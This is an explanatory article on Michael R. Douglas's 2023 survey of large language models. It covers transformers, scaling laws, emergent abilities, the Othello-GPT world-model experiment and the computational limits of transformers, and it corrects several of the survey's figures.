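# Michael R. Douglas's survey "Large Language Models" (2023): its claims and reception

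## What is the survey, and how have readers received it?

*Large Language Models* (2023), by Michael R. Douglas, is a set of lecture notes on the technology behind ChatGPT, the conversational program that OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. Douglas, a string theorist, wrote the notes for mathematicians, physicists and other scientists who are comfortable with equations but may not know machine learning. He follows the history of large language models up to GPT-4, the most advanced one at the time, and defines mathematically how they work. He then asks how a system that only learns to predict the next word can do things that seem to need intelligence, a question he regarded as open.

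The survey has eight sections, an appendix on grammars and 146 references. Its first figure shows Minerva, a language model from 2022, solving a math problem. The task is to find m + n, given that the first n natural numbers have variance 10 and the first m even natural numbers have variance 16. The model writes out the two variance formulas, (n² − 1)/12 and (m² − 1)/3, solves for n = 11 and m = 7, and gets the correct answer, 18. Douglas comments, "At present nobody really understands how this works." Opinion in 2023 ranged from the belief that such models merely rearrange sentences from their training data to the belief that they learn sophisticated models of the world and that more computation alone will produce artificial general intelligence.

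### Author, origin and scope

When he wrote the notes, Douglas was at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications and in the physics department at Stony Brook University. Most of his scientific work is on string theory and its connections with mathematics. By his own account, he has followed AI fairly closely since the 1980s and in detail since 2016, and he gained practical experience of machine learning during eight years in quantitative finance. He writes as a well-informed outsider with a physics background. For example, he introduces a standard machine learning formula as the Boltzmann distribution, its name in physics. He thanks several people who work on getting computers to prove theorems, and theorem proving comes up repeatedly in the notes.

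The survey probably grew out of a talk of the same title that Douglas gave on 20 April 2023 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, in an informal seminar on machine learning for theoretical physicists. The institute lists the talk among its video lectures. According to its abstract, the talk would give a short overview of the state of the art, describe transformers (the network design behind these models) in detail, and discuss how word predictors can "perform other tasks displaying intelligence". The survey's abstract ends with the same phrase. Douglas never mentions the talk in the survey, so the link is inferred from the shared title and wording. The survey is written for mathematicians as well as physicists, and it adds a brief history.

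Douglas posted the notes on the preprint server arXiv on 11 July 2023 and replaced them with a second version on 6 October. The revision was probably slight, since the submission record gives the file size as 330 KB before and 331 KB after. It included a change to the bibliography, which now lists a survey by Wayne Xin Zhao and colleagues dated September 2023. In the October version, reference numbers in the text from 139 onward are one lower than the matching numbers in the bibliography, and two lower at the very end. For example, the text cites number 141 for a search method named "tree of thoughts", but entry 141 is a paper about tuning large networks.

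Douglas writes very little about the risks of AI. In his introduction he observes that ChatGPT has brought all the old hopes and fears about AI and robots into public discussion, and he thinks this is justified. He writes that the speed of progress makes it urgent to understand AI better, to forecast its capabilities and limits, and "to make wise decisions about its development and use". He does not discuss alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. He also does not discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique OpenAI used to shape ChatGPT's behaviour, although most readers in 2023 would have encountered large language models through ChatGPT.

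He comes nearest to this when he discusses reliability. He treats the models' habit of inventing facts and citations as a huge obstacle to practical use, and he mentions a suite of tests that measures bias and toxic language. He also notes that since March 2023 OpenAI has kept GPT-4's internal numbers, and even its basic design, secret. This is a loss for scientists, because one attraction of studying a language model rather than a brain is that the experimenter can see everything inside it.

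### Reception

It is not known how readers have received the survey. No confirmed citation, course listing, forum discussion, review or sustained critique has been found. This is only weak evidence that readers have neglected the survey, because it has the same title as the whole subject, which makes references to it hard to trace. Without such records, nobody can yet distinguish readers who used it as an introduction from those who shared or rejected Douglas's opinions.

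The only existing citation count for the survey is unreliable. Paperguide, a website that indexes research papers, lists 662 citations for a 2023 work called "Large Language Models" by Michael R. Douglas. Its undated record says the work was published in *Communications of the ACM*, where the survey did not appear. The abstract on the page comes from another piece, in which Fralick and colleagues explain the statistics behind ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The site has apparently merged several works that share a title, so it is unclear how many of the 662 citations are to Douglas's survey.

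Douglas points his readers to two other mathematical accounts of the transformer, one by Mary Phuong and Marcus Hutter and one by Richard Turner. *Large Language Models for Mathematicians*, aimed at the mathematicians who make up half of his audience, followed in December 2023.

### Basic terms

A language model assigns a probability to every string of words, with higher probabilities for strings that resemble its training text. It can use these probabilities to generate text by repeatedly adding a likely next word. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that does this with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

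The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Douglas gives an example from physics, splitting "supersymmetrization" into "super", "symmetry" and "ization". These pieces appear in many other words and help a newcomer guess the meaning. The example is tidier than usual, because most tokenizers choose pieces by how often letter sequences occur and often split words where a linguist would not.

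Training sets the parameters. Engineers start from random values and run text through the network. At each position they compare its prediction with the actual next word, and they shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that word more probable. They repeat this over a very large body of text, without programming in definitions of concepts such as "noun" or "variance".

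Researchers test what a trained model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items scored the same way for every model. BIG-bench, a standard benchmark when Douglas wrote, was first published with 204 language tasks, including translation, puzzles and common-sense questions. Scoring is easy when an item has one right answer, like Minerva's 18. Free text is harder to score, so researchers resort to measuring how closely the output resembles a reference answer. Douglas warns in a footnote that once a benchmark is public, its items can end up in the training text of later models, which may then answer from memory.

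### Symbolic and connectionist AI

Before defining anything about LLMs, Douglas describes two approaches to AI that date almost to the field's start in the mid-1950s. In the symbolic approach, people work out in detail how to do a task and then program that understanding into a machine. In the connectionist approach, they build a very general network and let it learn the task from data.

Douglas illustrates the symbolic approach with parsing, which means determining the grammatical structure of a string of words, much as schoolchildren do when they diagram a sentence. The approach starts with rules. One might be that a sentence consists of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and another that an article and a noun make a noun phrase. A parsing algorithm uses the rules to determine whether a string, such as "the cat went outside", is grammatical. If it is, the algorithm also identifies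 its structure, with "the cat" as one unit and "went outside" as the other. Douglas calls the approach symbolic because the rules and the algorithm have a clear meaning to the people who designed them, regardless of whether the words themselves mean anything.

The appendix has a grammar small enough to work through by hand. It generates arithmetic expressions, and slightly shortened it reads:

- EXPR → TERM + EXPR, or TERM
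- TERM → VALUE × TERM, or (EXPR), or VALUE
- VALUE → a number or a variable

The grammar generates an expression by starting with EXPR and repeatedly replacing a symbol on the left of an arrow with what is on the right. Douglas sets the expression y + 1 × x as an exercise. The first step turns EXPR into TERM + EXPR. The TERM becomes a VALUE and then y, which leaves y + EXPR. The remaining EXPR becomes a TERM, then VALUE × TERM. The VALUE becomes 1, and the last TERM becomes a VALUE and then x. These steps form a tree in which all of 1 × x descends from a single TERM, so multiplication correctly binds before addition, even though no rule specifies precedence.

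Grammars like this, with a single symbol on the left of every rule, are called context-free. They are good enough for programming languages and the formal languages of logic, but not for English, which has ambiguities and special cases. One remedy is to attach probabilities to the rules, so that a VALUE is, say, a number 75% of the time and a variable 25%. Douglas points out that this does not make the system connectionist, because the knowledge is still in explicit rules that a person can read.

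Symbolic methods did very well in formal domains such as chess, algebra and translating programming languages into machine code, where the rules hold without exception. In ordinary life, few rules hold in all cases, and covering even the likely cases takes an enormous number of them. To illustrate the scale, Douglas cites Cyc, an early expert system whose database holds over 25 million assertions. Wikidata, an open collection of facts, has more than a billion, but no systematic way to reason with them. He concludes that no approach can work if it depends on people carefully analysing knowledge bases of that size.

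The connectionist approach starts instead from examples. To teach a model to decide whether a picture shows a cat, an engineer collects many pictures labeled "cat" or "not cat", picks a flexible model with many parameters, and adjusts the parameters until the model's labels agree with the given ones. The important measure is generalization, which is how well the model does on pictures it has never seen. For text, nobody needs to supply labels because the next word in the text serves as the label.

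Before 2012, most people thought large neural networks were impractical, and Douglas reports two of their reasons. They expected a model with so many parameters to fit accidental patterns in its training data and fail on anything new. They also expected the search for good parameter values to get stuck at poor solutions, from which every small change makes things worse. The first worry turned out to be mistaken in practice. The second can be a real problem, but engineers can get around it, for reasons Douglas calls "partially understood". It is still often very hard to see how a trained network arrives at a particular output, because it has so many parameters.

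In 2012 a neural network beat all other approaches to computer vision. Neural networks next succeeded at chess with DeepMind's AlphaZero (Douglas puts this in 2016, but DeepMind announced the system in December 2017), and then transformers became the dominant approach to language processing. Douglas thinks the simplest explanation is the exponential growth of computing power and data. When both were scarce, building human understanding into a system gave it an advantage, but once they were plentiful, the human effort this required became the bottleneck. He credits the point to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. It is a good account of why neural networks succeeded when they did, but it doesn't explain what they have learned.

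Some researchers want to combine symbolic and neural approaches, using a symbolic component for logic and a neural one for images. Douglas asks whether the two approaches conflict at all. He suggests that a trained LLM may solve problems such as parsing with rules and algorithms like those a symbolic programmer would write, but that it finds them during training and stores them in its parameters in a form people cannot yet read. On this view, one network both learns a grammar and uses it, whereas a symbolic designer would write a separate algorithm for each task. The hypothesis is vague, as he says, and he adds that it needs specific mechanisms before anyone can test it.

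Some of that work existed for parsing by 2023, and Douglas describes it later in the notes. John Hewitt, Christopher Manning and colleagues examined BERT, a 2018 transformer trained to fill in missing words. BERT represents each word in its context as a list of about 1,000 numbers. The researchers took sentences that came with parse trees and looked for a way to compress these lists so that the distance between two words matched the number of steps between them in the tree. About 50 numbers per word were enough for this to work well. The lists therefore contained information about parse trees, although BERT had not been trained on any.

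In 2023, Haoyu Zhao and colleagues worked out how a transformer could run a standard parsing algorithm. The obvious objection is that the simplest construction is too large. Each word needs a list of numbers as long as the number of grammar symbols (such as TERM and VALUE) times the length of the sentence. A realistic English grammar has many hundreds of these symbols, so each list would need far more than 1,000 numbers. Douglas answers that about 20 symbols already allow fairly good parsing, and that a network can compress a long, orderly list into a shorter, messier one with little loss.

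The construction shows that a transformer could parse in this way, and the compressed distances show that something like a parse tree is available inside BERT. Neither result settles whether BERT does parse this way or uses the tree to predict words. To find out, an experimenter has to change BERT's internal numbers and see whether its predictions change to match.

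## How does the survey explain what an LLM is and why larger ones do better?

Douglas describes a network as a fixed calculation in three steps, whose parameters store whatever the network learns about grammar. The first step turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of p numbers. The second applies a function F, which takes the whole list of vectors and returns a single prediction vector v. The third converts v into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Older neural language models follow the same three steps, and transformers differ from them in the choice of F.

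### Tokens, vectors and probabilities

Before the first step, a tokenizer has to split the text into tokens. Ricardo Baptista, Andrew Stuart and Son Tran give a small example of byte-pair encoding, the usual method, in *Large Language Models: A Mathematical Formulation* (2026). In the string abcababc, the most common neighbouring pair is ab, so the algorithm replaces it with a new symbol, d, and gets dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, which the algorithm replaces with e to get ede. The text has shrunk from eight symbols to three, but the vocabulary is larger.

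Douglas explains embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, by starting with word counts. He counts how often each word occurs near each other word in a large body of text. Each word then has a long list of counts, and words with similar uses have similar lists. Standard statistical methods can compress these lists a great deal with little loss, and the compressed vectors carry some meaning. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the best match is "queen", provided the vectors have about 100 numbers or more. In an LLM, training sets the embeddings along with all the other parameters, so no counting is needed.

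In the third step the model compares v with each token's embedding by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(v·ι(w)/T) / Σ exp(v·ι(w′)/T)

Here ι(w) is the embedding of token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Raising the temperature T makes the probabilities more even and the output more varied.

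### Inside the transformer

F consists of two types of layer in alternation. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers work on each position separately. An attention layer takes in vectors u₁, u₂, … and puts out vectors v₁, v₂, … according to two formulas:

vᵢ = W Σⱼ cᵢⱼ uⱼ

cᵢⱼ = exp(uᵢ·B·uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ·B·uₖ)

Both sums run from position 1 to position i, so the result at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones. B and W are parameter matrices. B determines which features of two vectors count towards their score, and W transforms the weighted average.

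Suppose that, for the third token of a text, the scores of positions 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add to 11.11. Dividing by this total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output is W applied to 0.67u₁ + 0.24u₂ + 0.09u₃. The first token contributes most, but all three contribute.

Statisticians have long used this kind of average. An online notebook page, *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), identifies attention as kernel smoothing, which Nadaraya and Watson independently proposed in 1964. Kernel smoothing estimates the value at a new point by averaging the known values, with more weight on those from similar points. The notebook calls the name "attention" misleading, since human attention is selective and this average includes every available vector.

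A transformer runs many copies of the attention formula, called heads, in parallel, each with its own B and W, and joins their outputs end to end. The largest version of GPT-3 has 96 heads, each producing 128 numbers, for a combined vector of 12,288. The feed-forward layer then multiplies each vector by a matrix that makes it four times longer, sets the negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix that restores the original length. Each layer usually adds its result to its input instead of replacing it.

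The model also needs information about each token's position. Douglas represents each position with a vector made of sines and cosines of the position at various frequencies, though training can also set these vectors.

Training adjusts all these parameters to reduce the loss, the average of −log P over the tokens that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/20 adds about 3.0 to the total before averaging. Each training step moves the parameters down the slope of this loss, measured on one batch of text:

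θ → θ − η ∂L/∂θ

θ stands for the parameters and η for the learning rate. Douglas puts the batch at around a million words and the learning rate at around 10⁻⁴. In the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, report 3.2 million tokens and 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the largest model. They trained it on 300 billion tokens, which takes roughly 94,000 steps at that batch size.

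### How accurate is the recipe?

Douglas states without proof that a transformer has roughly 12Dp² parameters, where D is its depth in layers. The count can be reconstructed from the parts of one layer. In each head, B is usually the product of two thin matrices, and W is a third. Over all the heads, these three come to 3p² parameters. The feed-forward layer has two matrices of 4p² each, which brings the total to 11p². The remaining p² comes from a matrix that mixes the joined outputs of the heads. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, includes this matrix, but Douglas leaves it out of his definition. A table in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the same split into 3, 1 and 8.

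For GPT-3 the formula gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion parameters, and the token embeddings account for most of the difference from the published 175 billion. The count works only if each of the 96 layers contains both an attention part and a feed-forward part. Douglas writes in a footnote that the depth of 96 counts both types, which a reader could easily take to mean 48 of each.

Some of Douglas's other figures for GPT-3 need correcting. He gives its context window, the longest text it can process at once, as 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, but Brown and colleagues used 2,048 for every model in the family. He also lists a dataset of 500 billion tokens, but that is the size of the collection they drew on, and they trained on 300 billion.

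The survey defines perplexity as exp(−L), where L is the loss, but the sign should be positive. Douglas puts the perplexity of the best models at about 20, which matches exp(L) with L near 3, whereas exp(−3) is 0.05. The figure of 20 is also hard to interpret without knowing the test text. GPT-3 scored 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text, but by 2022 the Chinchilla model had scored 7.16 on a set of Wikipedia articles.

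Douglas joins position vectors onto the end of the token embeddings, while Vaswani and colleagues add the two vectors together, number by number. Both methods work, but according to *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023), engineers prefer adding when the vectors are long, because joining takes more memory and adding long vectors distorts the content very little.

Douglas makes a more serious mistake about word order when he writes that, without position vectors, the output of attention would be "invariant under a general permutation of the input vectors". This would be nearly right if every position attended to the whole text, because shuffling the inputs would then only shuffle the outputs. But in his own formula, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The output for "bites" therefore mixes "bites" with "man" in "man bites dog", but with "dog" in "dog bites man".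 The next attention layer receives different vectors in the two cases, so the model can pick up word order without position vectors. Douglas goes on to wonder why a symmetry that language plainly breaks should be useful in a language model, but the models he is describing don't have that symmetry.

The recipe also leaves out the training on human feedback that turned such a model into ChatGPT. But its account of the core design has lasted. In 2026, Baptista, Stuart and Tran still describe next-token prediction with attention as the dominant approach, though they expect competition from designs whose computation grows more slowly with the length of the text. In a standard transformer, the computation for attention grows with the square of that length.

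### Scaling laws

Training GPT-3 cost tens of millions of dollars by the estimates Douglas cites, so it was important to predict the benefit in advance. Kaplan and colleagues had shown that this was possible, at least for the loss. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that the loss fell along smooth curves. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

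Douglas gives their combined formula, with P for the number of parameters and D now for the number of training tokens:

L(P, D) = [(P_c/P)^(α_P/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

P_c and D_c are fitted constants. With unlimited data the second term vanishes, leaving L = (P_c/P)^(α_P). Kaplan and colleagues measured α_P as about 0.076 and α_D, the matching exponent for data, as about 0.095. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5%, since 2^(−0.076) ≈ 0.95. Starting from a loss of 3, that lowers the perplexity from about 20 to about 17. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

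One hypothesis Douglas reports for why the loss follows a power law is that the data, although written as very long vectors, lie on a curved surface of much lower dimension d. A model with P parameters can divide that surface into about P patches and fit a simple function on each. Halving the width of the patches takes 2^d times as many, so the width shrinks as P^(−1/d). If the function on each patch is linear, the error shrinks as the width squared, and a loss that depends on the square of the error shrinks as P^(−4/d). The measured exponent for parameters, 0.076, would give d near 53. The exponent for data should also be 4/d, but its measured value, 0.095, gives d near 42. Douglas doubts that the two exponents really differ.

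A bigger problem is that the formula he prints lets the loss fall to zero. Text is partly unpredictable, and no model can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their curves would have to flatten eventually. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla paper, built this into their formula:

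L(P, D) = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Douglas cites the paper only for its advice on balancing model size against data, although its formula had been published more than a year before he wrote.

The floor greatly affects how much scale helps. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a full set of constants fitted to web text, with a floor of about 1.87 and both exponents equal to 0.353. These constants imply that, with unlimited data, doubling a model of 100 million parameters would cut the loss by about 6%, much as Kaplan and colleagues found. Doubling one of 175 billion would cut it by only about 0.6%, because nearly all the remaining loss is floor. Brown and colleagues, who extended the earlier curve by two orders of magnitude in computing power, saw at most a slight departure from a pure power law.

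The Chinchilla formula also changed how developers spend their computing budgets. Training takes about 6PD arithmetic operations, so for a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. The P that minimizes the loss under that constraint grows as the budget to the power β/(α + β), which is a square root when the exponents are equal. With ten times the budget, a developer should then use about three times the parameters and three times the data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended about five times the parameters and twice the data. To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same computing power as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, and scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects.

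Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that this made no real difference to the fit or to the advice to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. They then shifted every model's parameter count up or down by a constant to test how sensitive the results were to larger errors. The floor stayed between 1.565 and 1.897, but the parameter exponent ranged from 0.199 to 0.481. Under the surface hypothesis, an exponent of 0.353 implies a dimension of about 11 instead of 53, and the full range of exponents implies dimensions from about 8 to 20. Unless someone measures the dimension independently, the hypothesis is compatible with almost any exponent.

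The formula is also better at dividing up a computing budget than at forecasting loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula is poor at predicting the loss of larger training runs from smaller ones, and that its errors grow as the gap in computing power widens.

The best recent theory, from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues' *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), starts from two measurable properties of text. Tokens that are further apart are less correlated, and the next token becomes easier to predict as the context grows. Both effects follow power laws. In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√D, so a model can learn only from stronger ones. More data lets it detect weaker correlations and therefore use longer contexts. The scaling law's exponent for data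 is then the exponent for predictability divided by twice the exponent for correlation.

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, the measured values are 0.325 and 0.88, which predict a data exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, 0.265 and 0.94 predict 0.141. Small transformers trained from scratch matched both predictions within the margin of error. This test is much stricter than any applied to the surface hypothesis, because no constant could be adjusted to fit the results. However, the useful context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while leading models take in more than 100,000. The theory also explains only the exponent for data, not the one for parameters.

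Researchers have not settled whether the power laws of language cause scaling laws. In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Debowski (2025) derives a scaling law from the way word frequencies fall off in ordinary text, but does not predict the exponents seen in practice. Cagnetta and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which power-law scaling appeared even though the training data had no power-law structure.

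### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

A lower loss means a model predicts words better, and Douglas sees no strong prior reason why that should bring new skills. Yet GPT-3 and related models could write computer code from an English description, a task at which smaller models were almost useless.

Douglas compares scaling up LLMs to particle physics. An accelerator's reach depends on the energy of its particles, and its size matters only as a means to that energy. Physicists could calculate the energy before building the machine, but not what they would find. From the 1950s to the 1970s they found many new particles, each of which appeared only above a sharp energy threshold. In the analogy, loss corresponds to energy and abilities correspond to particles. Chinchilla fits the comparison well. It was a quarter of Gopher's size but did better at predicting text and on most tests. It still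 did worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, so the loss doesn't determine everything.

The analogy depends on thresholds, and Douglas admits that nobody had clearly identified any. He cites both sides of the dispute but doesn't describe their evidence. Jason Wei and colleagues argued for emergence in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, but scores rose sharply at that size.

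Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from the scoring. Under exact-match scoring, a ten-token answer counts only if all ten tokens are right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time, independently of the others, scores 11%. At 95% per token it scores 60%, so steady improvement on each token looks like a jump in the score. They found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-bench occurred under two scoring rules, one of which was exact match. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, GPT-3's improvement became smooth.

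This explains many of the jumps, but a later experiment suggests it doesn't explain all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of text and tested them repeatedly during training. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On MMLU and on a set of school mathematics problems, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. The MMLU threshold remained when the researchers switched to scores that give partial credit. This is close to what Douglas was looking for. The figure of 2.2 depends on the tokenizer and the training text, which fits his suggestion that thresholds would show up only if researchers controlled for the training text and the details of the task.

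## Does the survey hold that LLMs reason, understand or model the world?

The loss at which a skill appears does not show how a network performs it. Douglas thinks LLMs could learn internal models of the world, and he points to one small network that did. In his view, decades of work in cognitive science and AI support the intuition that a system with LLMs' abilities must contain such models and reason fairly generally. But he warns that a network might instead exploit superficial patterns in its input, much as Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to its questioner's cues.

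His opening example, the variance problem that Minerva solved, fits either view. Even numbers are twice the natural numbers, so their variance is four times as large, and the denominator in the formula is 3 instead of 12. Minerva could have produced the same answer by fitting both formulas from its training text into a familiar pattern of worked solution, or by using something general it had learned about variances and equations. The example was also selected from Minerva's successes, and Minerva solved only about half of its problems.

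To explain how a model performs a task, Douglas wants more than correct answers. He wants an algorithm or circuit that performs the task, and arguments that the trained model actually uses it. Researchers have found one small circuit in transformers called the induction head. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, attention matches the two A's and the circuit predicts B.

The probes that recover parse trees from BERT don't meet this standard, because BERT might never use the information they recover. In "the cat went outside", for example, a probe could recover that "the" and "cat" are two steps apart in the tree, through their shared noun phrase, while "cat" and "went" are four steps apart.

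### The Othello experiment

Douglas's main example goes further, because the experimenters also changed the network's internal activity. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on the board game Othello. Two players, one playing black and the other white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour.

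The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, such as "E3 D3", with one token for each of the 60 playable squares. It did not receive the board, the rules or which squares are neighbours. It learned to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned which moves are legal but not how to win.

After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another version without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on the ordinary test games was still only 0.02%.

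They then trained probes to determine from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes, themselves small neural networks, were wrong for 1.7% of squares. A powerful probe might have computed the board itself from traces of the moves, so the researchers also tried probes on an untrained network. Those were wrong for about 26% of squares, so most of the computation must have happened in the trained network.

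Finally, the researchers picked a square and changed the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed a different disc there. They let the network finish its calculation and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 test positions, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These cases are especially convincing because no list of moves in the training data could have led to such a board.

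The experiment shows that the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. It doesn't show how the network works out the board, so it meets only part of Douglas's standard.

### The sceptics and Douglas's answers

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only to predict language can never learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as a speaker's intention, and the training text contains only the words. Douglas is not convinced, though he gives no detailed reply.

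Othello-GPT provides part of an answer to the objection, since it built a representation of a board it had never seen from lists of moves alone. *Representation in large language models*, a 2025 philosophy paper, counts some of the experimental evidence as strongly against a related claim by Bender and other colleagues, that language models lack a "model of the world". But a list of moves determines the board completely, whereas a text can be vague or false. Othello-GPT also has nothing that connects the token C4 with a physical square, so anyone who thinks meaning requires such a connection can accept the experiment and still hold the objection.

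Kyle Mahowald and colleagues made a narrower argument. They credited LLMs with formal linguistic competence, which is command of a language's rules and patterns, but not with functional competence, the ability to use language for things like reasoning. In Douglas's paraphrase, the models solve problems by manipulating language with rules and lack the other mechanisms of human thought. He answers that nobody has good intuitions about what a system with billions of rules can do. This is a fair warning against underestimating such systems, but it gives no reason to think that rules are enough.

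A related hypothesis in cognitive science is that the mind consists of modules, with separate ones for language, for physical and geometric reasoning, and for understanding other people. Formal logic and mathematics seem to engage different brain regions from language. If LLMs resemble only the language module, their progress should eventually stall. Douglas reports this as a possibility without endorsing it. The evidence is about human brains and doesn't settle whether training on text could produce specialized circuits inside one network.

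Sceptics also point to mistakes in spatial reasoning. If A is in front of B and B is in front of C, then A is in front of C. A system that stores each object's distance from the observer can hardly get this wrong, because it only has to compare numbers. Frequent mistakes therefore suggest that a model has no such representation or can't use it well. Douglas replies that models released a year later often don't make the same errors, so strong conclusions are premature.

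That reply is a good answer to anyone who treats a current mistake as a permanent limit. But it doesn't show that the newer model represents space, because the model might just have learned more rules. Douglas himself observes that a set of rules can cover any number of cases without any clear reason why it should cover them all.

Douglas himself thinks there is "no barrier in principle" to LLMs building internal, non-linguistic models of the world, and he calls Othello-GPT a nice demonstration of what is possible. He adds that this does not mean LLMs can learn every model.

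### What can a transformer compute?

One reason for that caveat comes from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input. Douglas reports that the problems a transformer can solve in one pass are roughly those in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. The circuits may grow wider as the input grows, but their depth is fixed.

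Suppose someone shuffles five cups by following a long list of instructions, and you have to work out where each cup ends up. The obvious method takes one step per instruction. A faster method combines the instructions in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. It takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions, but the number of rounds still grows with the list. Nobody knows a method that uses a fixed number of rounds for lists of every length, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists in TC⁰, though they have not proved it.

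The limit applies to a single pass, and an LLM makes a new pass for every token it writes. Douglas notes this and concludes that the LLM acts as a finite state machine whose state is the text in its context window. That is correct for a window of fixed size, but being finite hardly restricts the LLM in practice. With 50,000 possible tokens and GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, the machine has more than 10^9,600 states.

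Theorists have worked out what the extra passes add if the text can keep growing. Two months before the survey appeared, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved limits on what transformers of bounded depth can do directly on tasks such as evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving linear equations. In the same paper, *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, they showed that writing out intermediate steps overcomes these limits.

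In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal related the number of steps to standard complexity classes. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues followed with *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), whose title states the result. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results still place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰. The main results are:

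| Intermediate steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Roughly TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

In the proofs, the transformer typically imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each written token records part of the machine's state or memory, and the next pass uses that record to carry out one more step. In the cups example, the model would write down the new arrangement after every instruction. Minerva also wrote out its steps, so the limit on a single pass does not establish whether it could reason about variances.

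These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. The extra computation also doesn't have to appear as text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes looped transformers, which gain extra steps by running the same layers repeatedly.

### How does Othello-GPT work out the board?

Othello-GPT can't work out the current position by replaying the game move by move, as a person would, because it has only eight layers and a game can have 60 moves. Later researchers therefore wanted to know what it does instead.

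Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, that the model's representation of the board is simpler than it had seemed. Li and colleagues had also tried linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the model's internal numbers, but these were wrong for more than 20% of squares. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to identify discs as "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, and reached 99.6% accuracy.

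The difference came from the labels, because a disc that counts as "mine" is black on Black's turns and white on White's, and a weighted sum can't capture that switch. Douglas had introduced nonlinear probes on the grounds that many structures are too intricate to show up in linear relations, but in his main example the intricacy came from the experimenters' choice of labels. Editing also became easier, since adding a single vector at each layer was enough to flip a disc. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 with no edit.

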